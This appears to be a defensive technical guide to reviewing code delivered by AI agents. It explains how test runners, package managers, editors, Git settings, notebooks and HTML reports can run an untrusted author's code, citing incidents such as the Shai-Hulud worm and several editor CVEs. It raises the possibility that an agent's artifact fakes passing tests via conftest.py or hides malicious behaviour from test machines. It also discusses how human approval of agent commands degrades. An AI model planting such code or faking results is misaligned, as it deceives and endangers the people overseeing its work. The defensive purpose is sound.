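Testing tools must find a project's tests before running them. pytest, a testing tool for Python, does this by importing the test files. It also imports files named `conftest.py`, which hold shared setup code. The option `--collect-only` lists the tests without running them, but pytest still imports these files to make the list.

Documentation tools often import code too. Python's built-in `help()` function and its `pydoc` command import a module to find its *docstrings*, the descriptions that programmers write inside the code. Sphinx, a program that builds documentation websites, does the same when a project uses its `autodoc` extension. Sphinx also runs its settings file, `conf.py`, as Python code.

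Type checkers and linters look for mistakes in code, and most can do so without importing it. But a project's settings for mypy, a type checker, can name plugins, which are Python modules that mypy loads and runs. Pylint, a linter, also accepts plugins. The researchers who ran code on CodeRabbit's server did so through a checking tool's settings.

| Review step | What it can run | Safer alternative |
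|---|---|---|
| List tests with `pytest --collect-only` | Test files, `conftest.py` and everything they import | Search the text for test functions |
| Read help with `help()` or `pydoc` | The module and its package's `__init__.py` | Read the docstrings in the source |
| Build documentation with Sphinx | `conf.py` and, with `autodoc`, the documented modules | Read the documentation's source files |
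| Check types with mypy | Plugins named in the project's settings | Use the reviewer's own settings file |
| Look for mistakes with Pylint | Plugins and start-up code named in the project's settings | Use the reviewer's own settings file |

Python's `ast` module can show a file's structure without importing it. `ast.parse` turns the text of `greeting.py` into a tree of statements. A short script can then list the three functions, the decorator and the call in the default argument without printing any of the file's messages. The same method can list every module that a package imports, which helps a reviewer decide what else to read.

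`ast` reads only source code, but Python can also load compiled modules without source, and it keeps compiled copies of other modules in folders named `__pycache__`. An AI agent's folder might include either kind of file. Before running anything, a reviewer can delete the `__pycache__` folders from their working copy so that Python compiles the source they have read. The reviewer needs to examine compiled modules without source separately or reject them.

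### Files that Python reads at start-up

Python can run code from an installed package before the first line of a program. When Python starts, it looks in the folders where packages are installed for files whose names end in `.pth`. Most lines in these files name extra folders to search for modules, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. These lines run every time Python starts in that environment, even if the program never uses the package that supplied the file.

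*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to change this feature, notes that recent attacks have used it. Python 3.15 adopted a replacement, in which a package lists its start-up functions in a separate `.start` file. The functions must be in ordinary modules, where people and scanners can examine them more easily. Warsaw's draft gives packages three years before Python stops executing the old `import` lines. It also acknowledges that a malicious package can still run code at start-up through the new files.

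A `.pth` file in an ordinary project folder does nothing, because Python doesn't look for one there. The risk begins when the reviewer installs the package or starts Python from a *virtual environment* (a folder with its own Python command and installed packages) that came with the artifact. Starting Python with the `-S` option skips the start-up files but also stops programs from finding installed packages in the usual way.

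### Building a Python package

Python packages come in two forms. A *source distribution* contains the code as its developers wrote it and instructions for building it. A *wheel* is a ZIP archive of files ready to copy into place. pip, Python's standard installer, uses a wheel by default if it finds a suitable one. Otherwise it downloads the source distribution and builds a wheel from it.

A standard called PEP 517 lets each project choose the program that builds it, or *build backend*, by naming it in a text file, `pyproject.toml`. The most common backend, setuptools, runs the project's `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program, if there is one. A project can also include its own backend.

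| What pip does with a source package | Can the package's author run code? |
|---|---|
| Reads `pyproject.toml` | No |
| Installs the backend in a temporary environment | Yes, if the backend or one of its dependencies also has to be built from source |
| Calls the backend to find out what else the build needs | Yes |
| Calls the backend to get the package's name, version and dependencies | Yes |
| Calls the backend to build a wheel | Yes |
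| Copies the wheel's files into place | No |

pip's documentation calls the temporary environment "isolated", but this means only that the build uses separate Python packages. The backend can still read the reviewer's files and use the network.

pip may have to run the backend just to learn a package's dependencies, because they can vary from one machine to another. For example, a `setup.py` file might add a package only on Windows. `pip download` and `pip install --dry-run` also need this information, so either command can run the author's code even though neither installs anything. A reviewer who wants only the list of dependencies should read `pyproject.toml` as text. If the file marks the dependencies as `dynamic`, a program works out the list, and the reviewer can read that program before deciding whether to run it.

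Installing a wheel doesn't run any of its code, because the format has no install scripts. With the option `--only-binary :all:`, pip fetches only wheels. The option doesn't help with a folder of source code from an AI agent, because pip has to build the folder before installing it.

A wheel can contain `.pth` or `.start` files, which, once installed, can run code the next time Python starts. This could happen the next time the reviewer runs pip, which is itself a Python program. Listing the wheel's contents before installing it will reveal any `.pth` or `.start` files. A wheel may also differ from the source code supplied with it, so someone who reads the source and then installs the wheel may install code they haven't reviewed, unless they compare the two.

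### npm's install scripts and the Shai-Hulud worm

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript. An npm package can list commands called *lifecycle scripts* in its `package.json` file, and npm runs some of them during installation. Honest packages use these scripts to compile code for the user's machine or to download a large program such as a web browser. Until July 2026, npm ran them by default for every package it installed, including dependencies of dependencies. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) describes this as handing control of the machine to every package in the tree.

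In September 2025, attackers used install scripts to spread Shai-Hulud, a *worm* (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next). Its code ran just after npm installed an infected package. The code searched the machine for credentials, and if it found one that could publish to npm, it released infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second version infected hundreds more in November 2025. Its code ran before the installation finished, so even an installation that later failed could expose the victim's credentials.

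Developers could become victims just by installing an infected package, even if they never used it. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that nearly every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, before any of the application's own code loaded. In a blog post, Stéphane Robert describes another install-time attack on June 17, 2026, which involved 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, and more than 286 malicious versions.

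pnpm, a rival package manager, had stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025. Robert checked the release dates and found that npm followed eighteen months later, in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three changes to the defaults in npm 12:

- npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them.
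- It no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories unless the user or project allows it.
- The same applies to dependencies from other web addresses.

The first change also covers packages without an install script. npm used to compile any package with a build file named `binding.gyp`, and compiling it could also run code. Gooding reports that a series of attacks called Miasma used this method, which scanners missed if they checked only the listed scripts. The second change closes a way for a Git dependency to run code even when the user had disabled scripts, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

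GitHub is also restricting the access tokens that let automated systems publish without a second login step. From around January 2027, it expects to require a person's approval before a package published with such a token becomes public. That should slow worms that spread by stealing tokens.

These measures do not stop attackers from taking over maintainers' accounts. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* asks whether the new default reduces the risk or only moves it elsewhere. For developers who run a package soon after installing it, the default may mostly move the risk, since malicious code can be in the package itself instead of its install script. Reviewers gain more because they often install packages only to search or scan them and may never run them.

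Waiting before installing new releases helps in either case. Since version 11, pnpm has by default refused package releases less than a day old, which gives security companies time to find malicious ones. npm's *Config* lists a similar setting, `min-release-age`, but it is off by default.

### Defaults that trust the project under review

npm 12's new defaults protect a trusted project from its dependencies. But when a reviewer receives a folder from an AI agent, the project itself is untrusted, and npm 12 still runs the project's own install scripts. According to npm's documentation, running `npm install` in the project's folder also runs its `prepare` script.

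The artifact's author may also have written the list of approved dependencies, since npm keeps it in the project's `package.json` and pnpm keeps it in the project's `pnpm-workspace.yaml`. pnpm's *Build Settings* warns that "a cloned repository is not a trust root", and pnpm does not accept signing keys or the address of a shared build cache from `pnpm-workspace.yaml`. It does accept build approvals from that file. This makes sense for a team that shares its decisions, but a reviewer should treat the approvals as claims by the artifact's author.

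With npm, the simplest protection is the `--ignore-scripts` option, which turns off install scripts in both the project and its dependencies. It also turns off the newer `.npm-extension.mjs` file, which can run code during installation. The reviewer should pass the option on the command line, because a project's settings override the user's saved settings, but command-line options override both. Adding `--allow-git=none` to the command blocks Git dependencies.

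In pnpm, the equivalent setting doesn't stop a project file named `.pnpmfile.mjs` from running, so the reviewer also needs the `--ignore-pnpmfile` option. By default, `pnpm run` and `pnpm exec` also install the project's dependencies if they are out of date, so someone who uses `pnpm run` to start a linter could set off an unintended installation. Setting `verifyDepsBeforeRun` to `error` makes pnpm stop instead.

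When a dependency has an unapproved script, npm 12 skips the script, prints a warning and completes the installation, while pnpm reports an error. Gooding notes that skipping a script can cause a confusing failure later, when the program tries to load a component that npm never compiled. A reviewer might then approve the script just to make the program work, much as people turn on `trust_remote_code` after a model fails to load. npm's approval tool shows the command that each script runs but not what the command does, so the reviewer still has to read the files involved. By default, an npm approval covers only one version of a package, so a later malicious version would need a new approval.

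A recent version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, may not come with npm 12 and its new defaults. According to a proposed change to WordPress, Node.js 24.20 comes with npm 11.19, and WordPress's own move to npm 12 is on hold. In npm 11, the approval list is only advisory and scripts still run, according to Debian's *npm-approve-scripts*. The command `npm --version` shows which version a machine has.

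### Rust build scripts and procedural macros

Building a program in Rust can run other people's code in two ways. A package can include a *build script*, normally called `build.rs`. Cargo, Rust's package manager, compiles and runs this script before it compiles the package. Developers use build scripts for jobs such as finding a system library. A package can also provide *procedural macros*, functions that the compiler runs to generate code. For example, a programmer can add one line above a data type, and a macro will write the code for saving values of that type to a file.

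Rust build scripts and procedural macros run with the user's normal privileges. Cargo runs them even for `cargo check`, which looks for errors without producing a finished program. Macros have to run because the compiler can't check code they haven't generated yet.

Code completion can also require running a project's code. rust-analyzer is a *language server*, a program that gives code editors suggestions and error messages. By default, it runs build scripts and procedural macros to offer suggestions about the code they generate. An editor extension may start rust-analyzer when the reviewer opens a Rust project, before they ask for any suggestions. Its settings can turn off both build scripts and procedural macros, but it then misses some suggestions and reports some false errors.

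Cargo has historically had no general option for building a project without running its dependencies' build scripts, and many packages would not compile if those scripts did not run. A reviewer who only wants to read the dependencies can use `cargo fetch`, which downloads them without building anything.

The table compares the default behaviour of the four package managers. The entries for pip and Cargo describe long-standing behaviour.

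| Package manager | Code from dependencies | The project's own code | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 11 | Runs install scripts | Runs install scripts | `--ignore-scripts` |
| npm 12 | Skips install scripts unless the project allows them | Runs install scripts | `--ignore-scripts` |
| pnpm 12 | Refuses unapproved install scripts and reports an error | Runs install scripts and `.pnpmfile.mjs` | `--ignore-scripts` with `--ignore-pnpmfile` |
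| pip | Runs the build backend for source packages, but nothing for wheels | Runs the build backend | `--only-binary :all:` for dependencies; don't install the project's folder |
| Cargo | Runs build scripts and macros when building or checking | The same | Use `cargo fetch` and read the code |

### Reading the code is not enough

A reviewer who never builds or runs code will miss many problems. If an AI agent reports that its classifier is 94% accurate, reading the training code may reveal an obvious mistake, but only running the model can confirm the figure. Some bugs appear only with particular data or when two operations overlap. An agent can also write code much faster than a person can read it. A review policy that forbids running code would therefore either reject most useful software or accept it without a proper check.

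Running the code can also miss malicious behavior, because a program might wait for a certain date or check whether it is on a test machine before doing harm. Reviewers therefore need to both read and run the code, and it makes sense to start by reading the files that would run first. In a small project these might be `pyproject.toml`, `setup.py`, the `__init__.py` files and `conftest.py`, which together could be shorter than a single ordinary module. If one of them does something unrelated to building or testing, the reviewer can stop before running anything.

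Dependencies are harder to check, because a modest JavaScript project can have hundreds. The reviewer can at least download them and build them in separate steps. With Cargo, the reviewer can run `cargo fetch` while connected to the network, then disconnect and run `cargo build --offline`. With npm, they can install with `--ignore-scripts`, disconnect, and then use `npm rebuild` to run the scripts they have approved. Some scripts will fail because they need to download something, which shows the reviewer which ones to investigate. Code that runs during an offline build can still read or damage files, but it can't send anything out while the machine is disconnected.

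The build should therefore run on a machine without valuable files or credentials, ideally one that the reviewer can discard afterwards. If the machine is kept, malicious code could remain on it and send out what it found once the connection returned. The finished program is as untrusted as its source code, so copying it to an ordinary laptop for a quick look would remove the protection.

A list of passed tests from such a machine is weak evidence that the code works if the author might be trying to deceive the reviewer. pytest runs the tests in the same process as the author's code, and `conftest.py` can change how pytest reports results. A better method is to give the program inputs that its author has not seen, save the outputs as plain text or numbers, and compare them with the correct answers on a different machine, where the program can't alter the comparison.

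## Code editors that act when a folder is opened

A reviewer who wants to read the code before running any of it will probably open the folder in a code editor. Most modern editors do more than display text, and some of their features can run the folder's code before the reviewer opens a file.

### What an editor runs

When an editor opens a folder containing a small JavaScript project, it reads the project's settings, which might include the indentation style and the location of a linter. It starts a language server, which may build part of the project to offer suggestions. It runs Git to mark changed files. It may also run *tasks*, commands that the project's developers have listed in a file so they can, for example, compile the code with one keystroke.

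Several of these steps get a program's name, or even the program itself, from the folder. JavaScript projects usually keep their packages in a subfolder called `node_modules`. VS Code's developers warned in 2021 that a simple edit could make the editor load a malicious linter from that subfolder instead of the one installed on the user's computer. Using the project's own linter gives everyone on a team the same version, but it also lets whoever supplied the folder choose a program that runs on the reviewer's machine.

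VS Code at first handled these risks separately. The Jupyter extension had its own warning, and so did the extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, which could run code as soon as a folder loaded. Users had to answer several slightly different questions about the same folder. In 2021, version 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, a single decision for the whole folder.

### Workspace Trust and Restricted Mode

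VS Code asks whether the user trusts the authors of the files in a folder. It asks about the authors because it can't tell whether code is malicious, while the user may know where the code came from. If the user says yes, the editor and its extensions may run the folder's code, and VS Code remembers the answer. Otherwise the folder stays in Restricted Mode, which limits six features:

| Feature | How it could run the author's code | What VS Code does in Restricted Mode |
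|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A file in the folder lists commands to run | Asks for trust before running tasks, or even listing them |
| Debugging | The debugger starts programs | Asks for trust first |
| Terminal | The shell may run start-up code from the folder | Blocks the terminal by default |
| Project settings | A setting can give the location of a program | Ignores the settings that could be dangerous |
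| Extensions | An extension may run files or obey settings in the folder | Turns off extensions that haven't declared support for Restricted Mode, and limits some others |
| AI agents | An agent can run commands, and text in the folder may influence it | Turns agents off |

The reviewer can still read and edit every file. Colour themes and syntax highlighting still work, because VS Code doesn't require trust for extensions that contain no executable code. The reviewer loses some suggestions and error messages, as well as the editor's view of the Git history.

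How well Restricted Mode protects a reviewer depends on which extensions they have installed. VS Code cannot stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode, and a well-meaning developer may wrongly mark an extension as safe.

Trust also applies to a location on disk, including all its subfolders. If a reviewer trusts a folder called `projects` and an AI agent later saves its work there, VS Code opens the new files with full trust and no warning. VS Code's documentation suggests keeping unfamiliar code under a separate, untrusted parent folder. VS Code also automatically trusts folders opened in a running Docker container or in GitHub Codespaces, which provides development machines in the cloud. The folder's code then runs on a different system from the reviewer's laptop, but that system may hold credentials too.

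### Three ways the check failed

Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code, includes Workspace Trust but ships with it turned off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that a folder could therefore contain a task that Cursor ran without asking when the user opened the folder.

People had known about the risk for almost two years. According to Imperva's *WP Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, someone reported it on GitHub in November 2023, and a maintainer replied that users could turn on Workspace Trust. Imperva found that just viewing a PHP file in Cursor could run a program named in the project's settings.

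Cursor's *Agent Security* still described Workspace Trust as off by default in September 2026. It warns that restricted mode breaks the editor's AI features and recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build, so users of the renamed editor should check the setting. They can turn Workspace Trust on by setting `security.workspace.trust.enabled` to `true` in their own settings. Oasis Security also suggests turning off automatic tasks and searching folders for `tasks.json` files that contain `"runOn": "folderOpen"`.

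The second failure was in a popular VS Code spell checker that could take its settings from a JavaScript file, which it ran as code. It was supposed to do this only in trusted folders. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25931 Detail*, however, it never checked VS Code's record of which folders the user trusted. It relied instead on its own setting, which was on by default and which the folder could also control. Opening an untrusted folder could therefore run the folder's code with the user's privileges.

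NVD lists version 4.5.4 as the fix, while a copy of developer streetsidesoftware's advisory, *vscode-spell-checker workspace trust bypass fix*, lists 4.5.6. Installing 4.5.6 or later provides the fix according to either source.

Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors, ran Git as soon as it detected a repository, without first checking whether the folder was trusted. Git then applied the folder's settings, including the performance setting that names a command for it to run. The Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* describes this flaw in versions up to 1.69.0. Manifold Security found the same weakness in seven command-line agents.

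Version 1.70.0 fixes the flaw by keeping extensions disabled in an untrusted folder if they declare that they don't support untrusted folders, as the built-in Git extension does. The developers also removed an older Git extension that had the same problem. Theia IDE, an editor built on the framework, now shows a trust dialog modelled on VS Code's.

### Git's settings, hooks and ownership check

Git keeps a repository's settings in a hidden subfolder called `.git`, along with *hooks*, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before it records a change. When someone clones a repository from a site like GitHub, Git copies the files and their history but not the sender's settings or hooks. But a person who receives the project as an archive or on a shared disk gets the whole `.git` folder, including the settings and hooks. An AI agent's work may well arrive this way.

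Since 2022, Git has not run in a repository that belongs to a different user account unless the user lists the folder under a setting called `safe.directory`. This check protects people who share a computer, where one user could otherwise plant a repository for another to enter by accident. It does little to protect a reviewer, because files that the reviewer unpacks from an archive belong to the reviewer's account, as do files created by an agent running under that account. The ownership check therefore passes, and Git applies the folder's settings.

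A reviewer can avoid the sender's settings and hooks by cloning the received folder with `git clone --no-local` and opening only the clone. The clone leaves out files the author never committed to Git, which often include large weights files, so the reviewer may need to examine those separately.

Cloning can still copy Git settings chosen by a repository's author. As the Eclipse Foundation notes, the author can put a second repository inside the first, and Git copies the nested repository's settings as ordinary files. They take effect if an editor or a person later runs Git inside that subfolder. Setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` makes Git ignore nested repositories of this kind unless the user names one directly. Git added this option in 2022 but left it off by default.

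### The dispute over trust prompts

In their 2021 post, VS Code's developers wrote that nobody had yet attacked users through the editor, but by January 2026 attackers had done so. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a campaign, attributed to North Korea, in which attackers sent developers a repository as part of a fake job application. If the developer opened the folder in VS Code and chose to trust it, a task in the folder installed a *backdoor*, a program that lets an attacker run further commands later.

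Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* summarises the argument that the report set off on Hacker News, which ran to about 300 comments. Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, argued that Workspace Trust was the protection against this attack and that the victims had clicked through it. Anyone unsure about a folder could decline to trust it and read it in Restricted Mode. Imms added that turning off automatic tasks would not protect people who trusted a malicious folder, because extensions could run its code in many other ways.

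Microsoft found a group of malicious repositories with three ways of starting the same backdoor, each triggered by a different ordinary action. One was opening and trusting the folder in VS Code.

Critics replied that people soon stop paying attention to a warning shown for almost every folder. The wording was also vague, saying only that the editor "may automatically execute files". One commenter had used VS Code for years without learning exactly what Restricted Mode does. Until June 2026, the dialog also appeared before users could look at the folder's contents. Xhaflaire advises developers to review a repository before trusting it, but doing so in VS Code then meant first declining to trust the folder.

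Imms accepted part of the criticism and suggested opening temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking. Imms highly doubted that the editor would ever open every folder that way, saying it would confuse users and change the editor too much.

Microsoft turned off automatic tasks by default in Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), released on February 4. On June 24, Visual Studio Code (2026) version 1.126 replaced the folder trust dialog with a banner. New folders now open in Restricted Mode, so the user can read the code before deciding whether to trust it. The same version removed a button that trusted the entire parent folder, because users could easily mistake it for the ordinary trust button beside it.

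The critics had the better argument about the dialog, though Imms was right that no default can make it safe to trust a malicious folder. The old design made people in a hurry click one of two buttons, one of which ran the folder author's code, while the new design protects anyone who ignores the question. Other editors still ask first. JetBrains' *Project security* describes a dialog that appears when a user first opens a project in IntelliJ IDEA. Zed, a newer editor, has opened unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode since December 2025.

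### How people respond to prompts

VS Code's new design resembles one that its developers tried and abandoned before releasing Workspace Trust. In early tests, folders opened in Restricted Mode with a small notification. Usage data showed that few people granted trust through the notification. In user studies, people didn't notice it, thought they had broken the editor and tried to fix it. The developers therefore switched to the dialog.

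The banner is more visible than the early icons, and more people have heard of Restricted Mode since 2021, so the design may work better this time. But a reviewer may still click "Trust" just to get missing suggestions back.

The best measurements come from a related prompt, in which a coding agent asks permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

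In a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The test also involved dozens of questions in a row, while opening a folder raises only one. Still, a developer who opens many folders can get used to saying yes. In the Cursor forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user asked for a way to trust every folder under their home directory, to avoid clicking through the prompt each time.

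### AI assistants that start with the folder

An AI coding assistant gives a folder more ways to run code. A project's settings can list *MCP servers*, which are helper programs that connect an AI model to outside tools and data. Starting one can run a program that the folder's author chose. A folder can also define hooks for the assistant, similar to Git's, that run a command when a session begins or before the model uses a tool. VS Code added these hooks in an update to version 1.109 and also reads them from Claude Code's project settings.

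The prompts often don't mention any of this. NameOcean's *The Trust Trap* compares the trust dialogs of four command-line assistants:

| Assistant | What the dialog tells the user about helper programs |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Lists their names |
| Cursor CLI | Mentions MCP in vague terms |
| Claude Code | Asks only whether the user created or trusts the project |
| Copilot CLI | Does not mention MCP |

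All four preselect the option to trust the folder. An earlier version of Claude Code offered a third choice, to trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. NameOcean notes that Anthropic has removed this choice, which would suit a reviewer who wants an assistant's help reading code but doesn't need the project's own tools.

Software makers also tend to add permissions to a decision the user has already made. Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release let agents run the scripts listed in a project's `package.json` without asking, if automatic approval of terminal commands was on. The developers reasoned that agents already required a trusted folder. Someone who had trusted a folder just to get code suggestions might not have expected this.

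VS Code turns its agents off in Restricted Mode, so a reviewer can't use them to examine an untrusted folder. IBM's assistant, Bob, works in an untrusted folder but ignores the project's settings and MCP servers and asks before using any tool. This is more useful to a reviewer, though the model still reads text that the folder's author wrote, and the reviewer has to judge each request.

### Safer ways to read a repository

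A plain text viewer, such as Notepad on Windows, gives a folder's author the fewest opportunities to run code, because it reads one file at a time and ignores the rest of the folder. Vim and Emacs are less suitable with their usual settings, since both can take instructions from special lines in the file they open. A reviewer using a plain viewer has to follow functions from file to file by hand, which is tolerable with ten files but very tedious with a thousand.

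If the repository is already on a site such as GitHub, the reviewer can read it in a web browser. The site's servers process the files and send back a page, so neither Git nor a language server runs on the reviewer's computer. The site also provides search and a history of changes. The reviewer should note which version they have read and download only that one. This method is less convenient for a folder that comes directly from an AI agent, because somebody has to upload it first. The site may also run automated jobs that the folder defines, so those should be turned off before the upload.

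Restricted Mode is the most comfortable of the three for a large project, but also the riskiest. It protects the reviewer only if the editor and every active extension follow the restriction, and the spell checker did not. A reviewer can reduce the risk by keeping a separate VS Code profile with no added extensions and saving untrusted folders outside any trusted location.

None of these methods guarantees that the reviewer sees what the computer will run. VS Code's developers warn that special Unicode characters can make malicious code look harmless. A reviewer can search the source files for non-ASCII characters and look closely at any that turn up. Such characters are rare in most code outside comments and text meant for users.

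## Notebooks, web pages and terminals that render output

A text editor can show the source of a notebook or report, but most reviewers want to see the finished page with its charts and tables. The program that displays that page has to interpret the source, which may include scripts. Even a plain text log can contain instructions for the terminal that displays it.

### What a notebook file contains

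A Jupyter notebook is a JSON file made up of cells. Code cells contain code, usually Python, and text cells contain Markdown, which is text with light formatting marks. The file can also store the outputs from each code cell's last run. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* explains that outputs can hold data labelled by type. For example, a notebook might store a table of results as both plain text and HTML, and Jupyter would normally display the HTML.

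Suppose an AI agent delivers a notebook with an introduction, a code cell that trains a classifier and another that draws an interactive chart. When the reviewer opens the notebook, the code cells don't run, but Jupyter formats the introduction and tries to display the saved outputs. The chart is the risky part because displaying it requires running JavaScript that the agent supplied.

Browsers restrict JavaScript partly by *origin*, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address. A script can control pages from its own origin but generally can't read pages from others. Jupyter's page controls a *kernel*, the process that runs the notebook's Python code. Jupyter warns that anyone who can exchange messages with a kernel can generally run any code. A malicious script in that page could therefore send the kernel Python code that reads the reviewer's files.

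### Jupyter's trust model

Jupyter handles this risk by tracking who produced each output. When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from a secret key and a digest (a fingerprint) of the notebook's contents. It stores the signature in a database that only that user can write to.

When someone opens a notebook, Jupyter computes the signature again and looks for it in the database. The file's author can't fake a match by editing the notebook, because the key and the database are on the reviewer's machine. The result determines how Jupyter treats the saved outputs:

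| Content | Untrusted notebook | Trusted notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Code cell | Waits for the user to run it | Waits for the user to run it |
| Text cell | Jupyter sanitizes it | Jupyter sanitizes it |
| Saved HTML output | Jupyter sanitizes it | Appears in full, and its scripts can run |
| Saved JavaScript output | Does not run | Runs when the notebook opens |

Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* defines sanitizing HTML as removing unwanted elements and attributes. If a page contains a paragraph, a script and a button that runs a script when clicked, a sanitizer might keep the paragraph, delete the script and keep the button without its action.

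Jupyter's security model depends on separate user accounts. If an AI agent runs and saves notebooks under the reviewer's account, Jupyter may treat their outputs as the reviewer's own. The agent could also mark a notebook as trusted from the command line. An agent whose work needs checking should therefore have its own account or, better, its own machine. Jupyter lets collaborators share a signature database so that they can see each other's outputs, but a reviewer shouldn't share one with the agent.

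### Re-running a notebook or marking it trusted

The *Notebooks* page of the manual for JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, says that interactive outputs stay hidden in an untrusted notebook. A reviewer who sees a gap where there should be a chart may choose "Trust Notebook" to display the chart. Jupyter then adds a new signature to its database without examining the notebook, and the saved scripts can run.

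Re-running the notebook is at least as dangerous, because it runs the author's Python code directly. Jupyter marks the new outputs as trusted because the reviewer produced them, even though the author wrote the code. In JupyterLab, re-running a single cell marks only that cell as trusted. If any other code cell is still untrusted, the whole notebook opens as untrusted next time.

Clearing the outputs is safer, because it removes the saved HTML and JavaScript without running anything. Saving the notebook then makes it trusted, because no untrusted outputs remain, and JupyterLab shows a shield with a checkmark. A reviewer could easily take the shield to mean that the code is safe, but clearing the outputs doesn't change the code.

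Clearing a notebook's outputs also deletes the results, so the reviewer should clear them in a copy. If they need a chart, they can ask the agent for an ordinary image file.

### marimo and nteract

marimo, a newer notebook program, stores notebooks as Python files. Importing such a file could run its code, so marimo's editor parses it instead. According to marimo's *Security*, the editor removes scripts from everything it displays until the user runs the first cell, then trusts later outputs. A reviewer who runs one harmless-looking cell therefore gives up some protection for the rest of the session.

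`marimo run` has no such protection, because it presents the notebook as a web application that the user has chosen to trust. The editor also applies most of the surrounding project's settings, and marimo advises people to open notebooks only from projects they trust. For notebooks from other projects, the `--untrusted` option opens a temporary copy in a container.

nteract, a desktop notebook program, allows scripts in outputs but confines them. Each output appears in its own *frame*, a page within the page, which the browser treats as having a different origin from the rest of the program. nteract's *Securing Notebooks* demonstrates the difference with an output that turns everything on its page olive green. In nteract only the output changes colour, while in JupyterLab the menus and sidebar turn olive too, because outputs share the page's origin.

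These frames use a browser feature called sandboxing. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, specifies that a sandboxed frame has its own isolated origin and, by default, can't run scripts or submit forms. Developers can restore individual permissions, as web.dev's *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames* explains. nteract allows scripts but not access to the main page's origin. That access would let outputs reach the user's files and command line.

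nteract's method does less damage if a malicious script gets through, while Jupyter's prevents more scripts from running in the first place. nteract also lets outputs load scripts from any HTTPS address, so a script can tell its author that someone has opened the notebook. Using both methods would be safer than using either alone, since frames can fail too. In molab, marimo's hosted service, a flaw let Markdown escape its frame and run code in the surrounding page. marimo fixed it on October 19, 2025.

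Notebooks can also list packages to install. nteract shows this list and doesn't start the kernel until the user approves it. If anyone changes the list later, the user must approve it again.

### A button that could run code in JupyterLab

In 2026, a flaw in JupyterLab let an untrusted notebook run code after a single click, even if the reviewer never ran a cell. Some JupyterLab buttons contain the name of a command to run when clicked, such as the command that runs a cell. JupyterLab's sanitizer also allowed these names in buttons in saved outputs, and JupyterLab ran the commands without checking where the buttons came from.

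INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026) lists JupyterLab before 4.5.7 and Jupyter Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 as affected. Jupyter's *Security releases* announces fixes in JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6. The button needed no script, so blocking JavaScript didn't help. The dangerous attributes have no built-in effect in the browser and worked only because JupyterLab acted on them.

The same releases fix a related flaw that let an attacker steal the token Jupyter uses to identify a user. OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026) notes that the victim had to open a malicious notebook and interact with it. An attacker with the token and network access to the server could then run code on it. Reviewers should therefore avoid clicking anything in an untrusted notebook's outputs, even in a fully updated program.

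### HTML reports, SVG pictures and Markdown

AI agents often deliver results as an HTML report. If a reviewer opens the file in a browser, the browser runs its scripts immediately without sanitizing them. The scripts can change the page, offer downloads and contact other computers, but they normally can't read the reviewer's other files or start programs unless the browser has a flaw.

The same report is more dangerous if a company's internal website displays it, because the report's scripts may be able to act as the logged-in reviewer. A reviewer who opens the file themselves can use a separate browser profile with no saved logins and turn off JavaScript, which will still leave a static report readable.

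Websites that display other people's HTML usually sanitize it. Many sanitizers parse the HTML, remove the dangerous parts and turn the rest back into text, which the browser then parses again. An attacker can exploit differences between the two parses. Browsers are now adding a built-in sanitizer, `setHTML`, that avoids the second parse. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge 146 and Firefox 148, but not in Safari.

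Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends combining `setHTML` with Trusted Types, a browser feature that can block older, unsafe ways of inserting HTML. Both work only if a website's developers use them, so they don't protect someone who opens an HTML file from disk.

Another defence is a *content security policy*, a list of rules for where the browser may load a page's scripts, pictures and other content from. For instance, the policy `default-src 'none'; img-src data:` blocks scripts and allows only pictures stored inside the page. The website or viewer that displays the report should set the policy, since a malicious author would leave it out.

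SVG images can contain scripts too, because the format describes shapes in text much like HTML. Browsers don't run these scripts when a page displays the file as an image, but they can when someone opens the file in its own tab. NVD's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) describes a JupyterLab flaw that depended on this difference. If a user opened a crafted SVG in JupyterLab's image viewer and then in a new tab, the file kept the origin of JupyterLab's page and could run code on the server. Versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 fix it. A reviewer who only needs to see a chart can ask for a PNG, which stores pixels and has no scripts.

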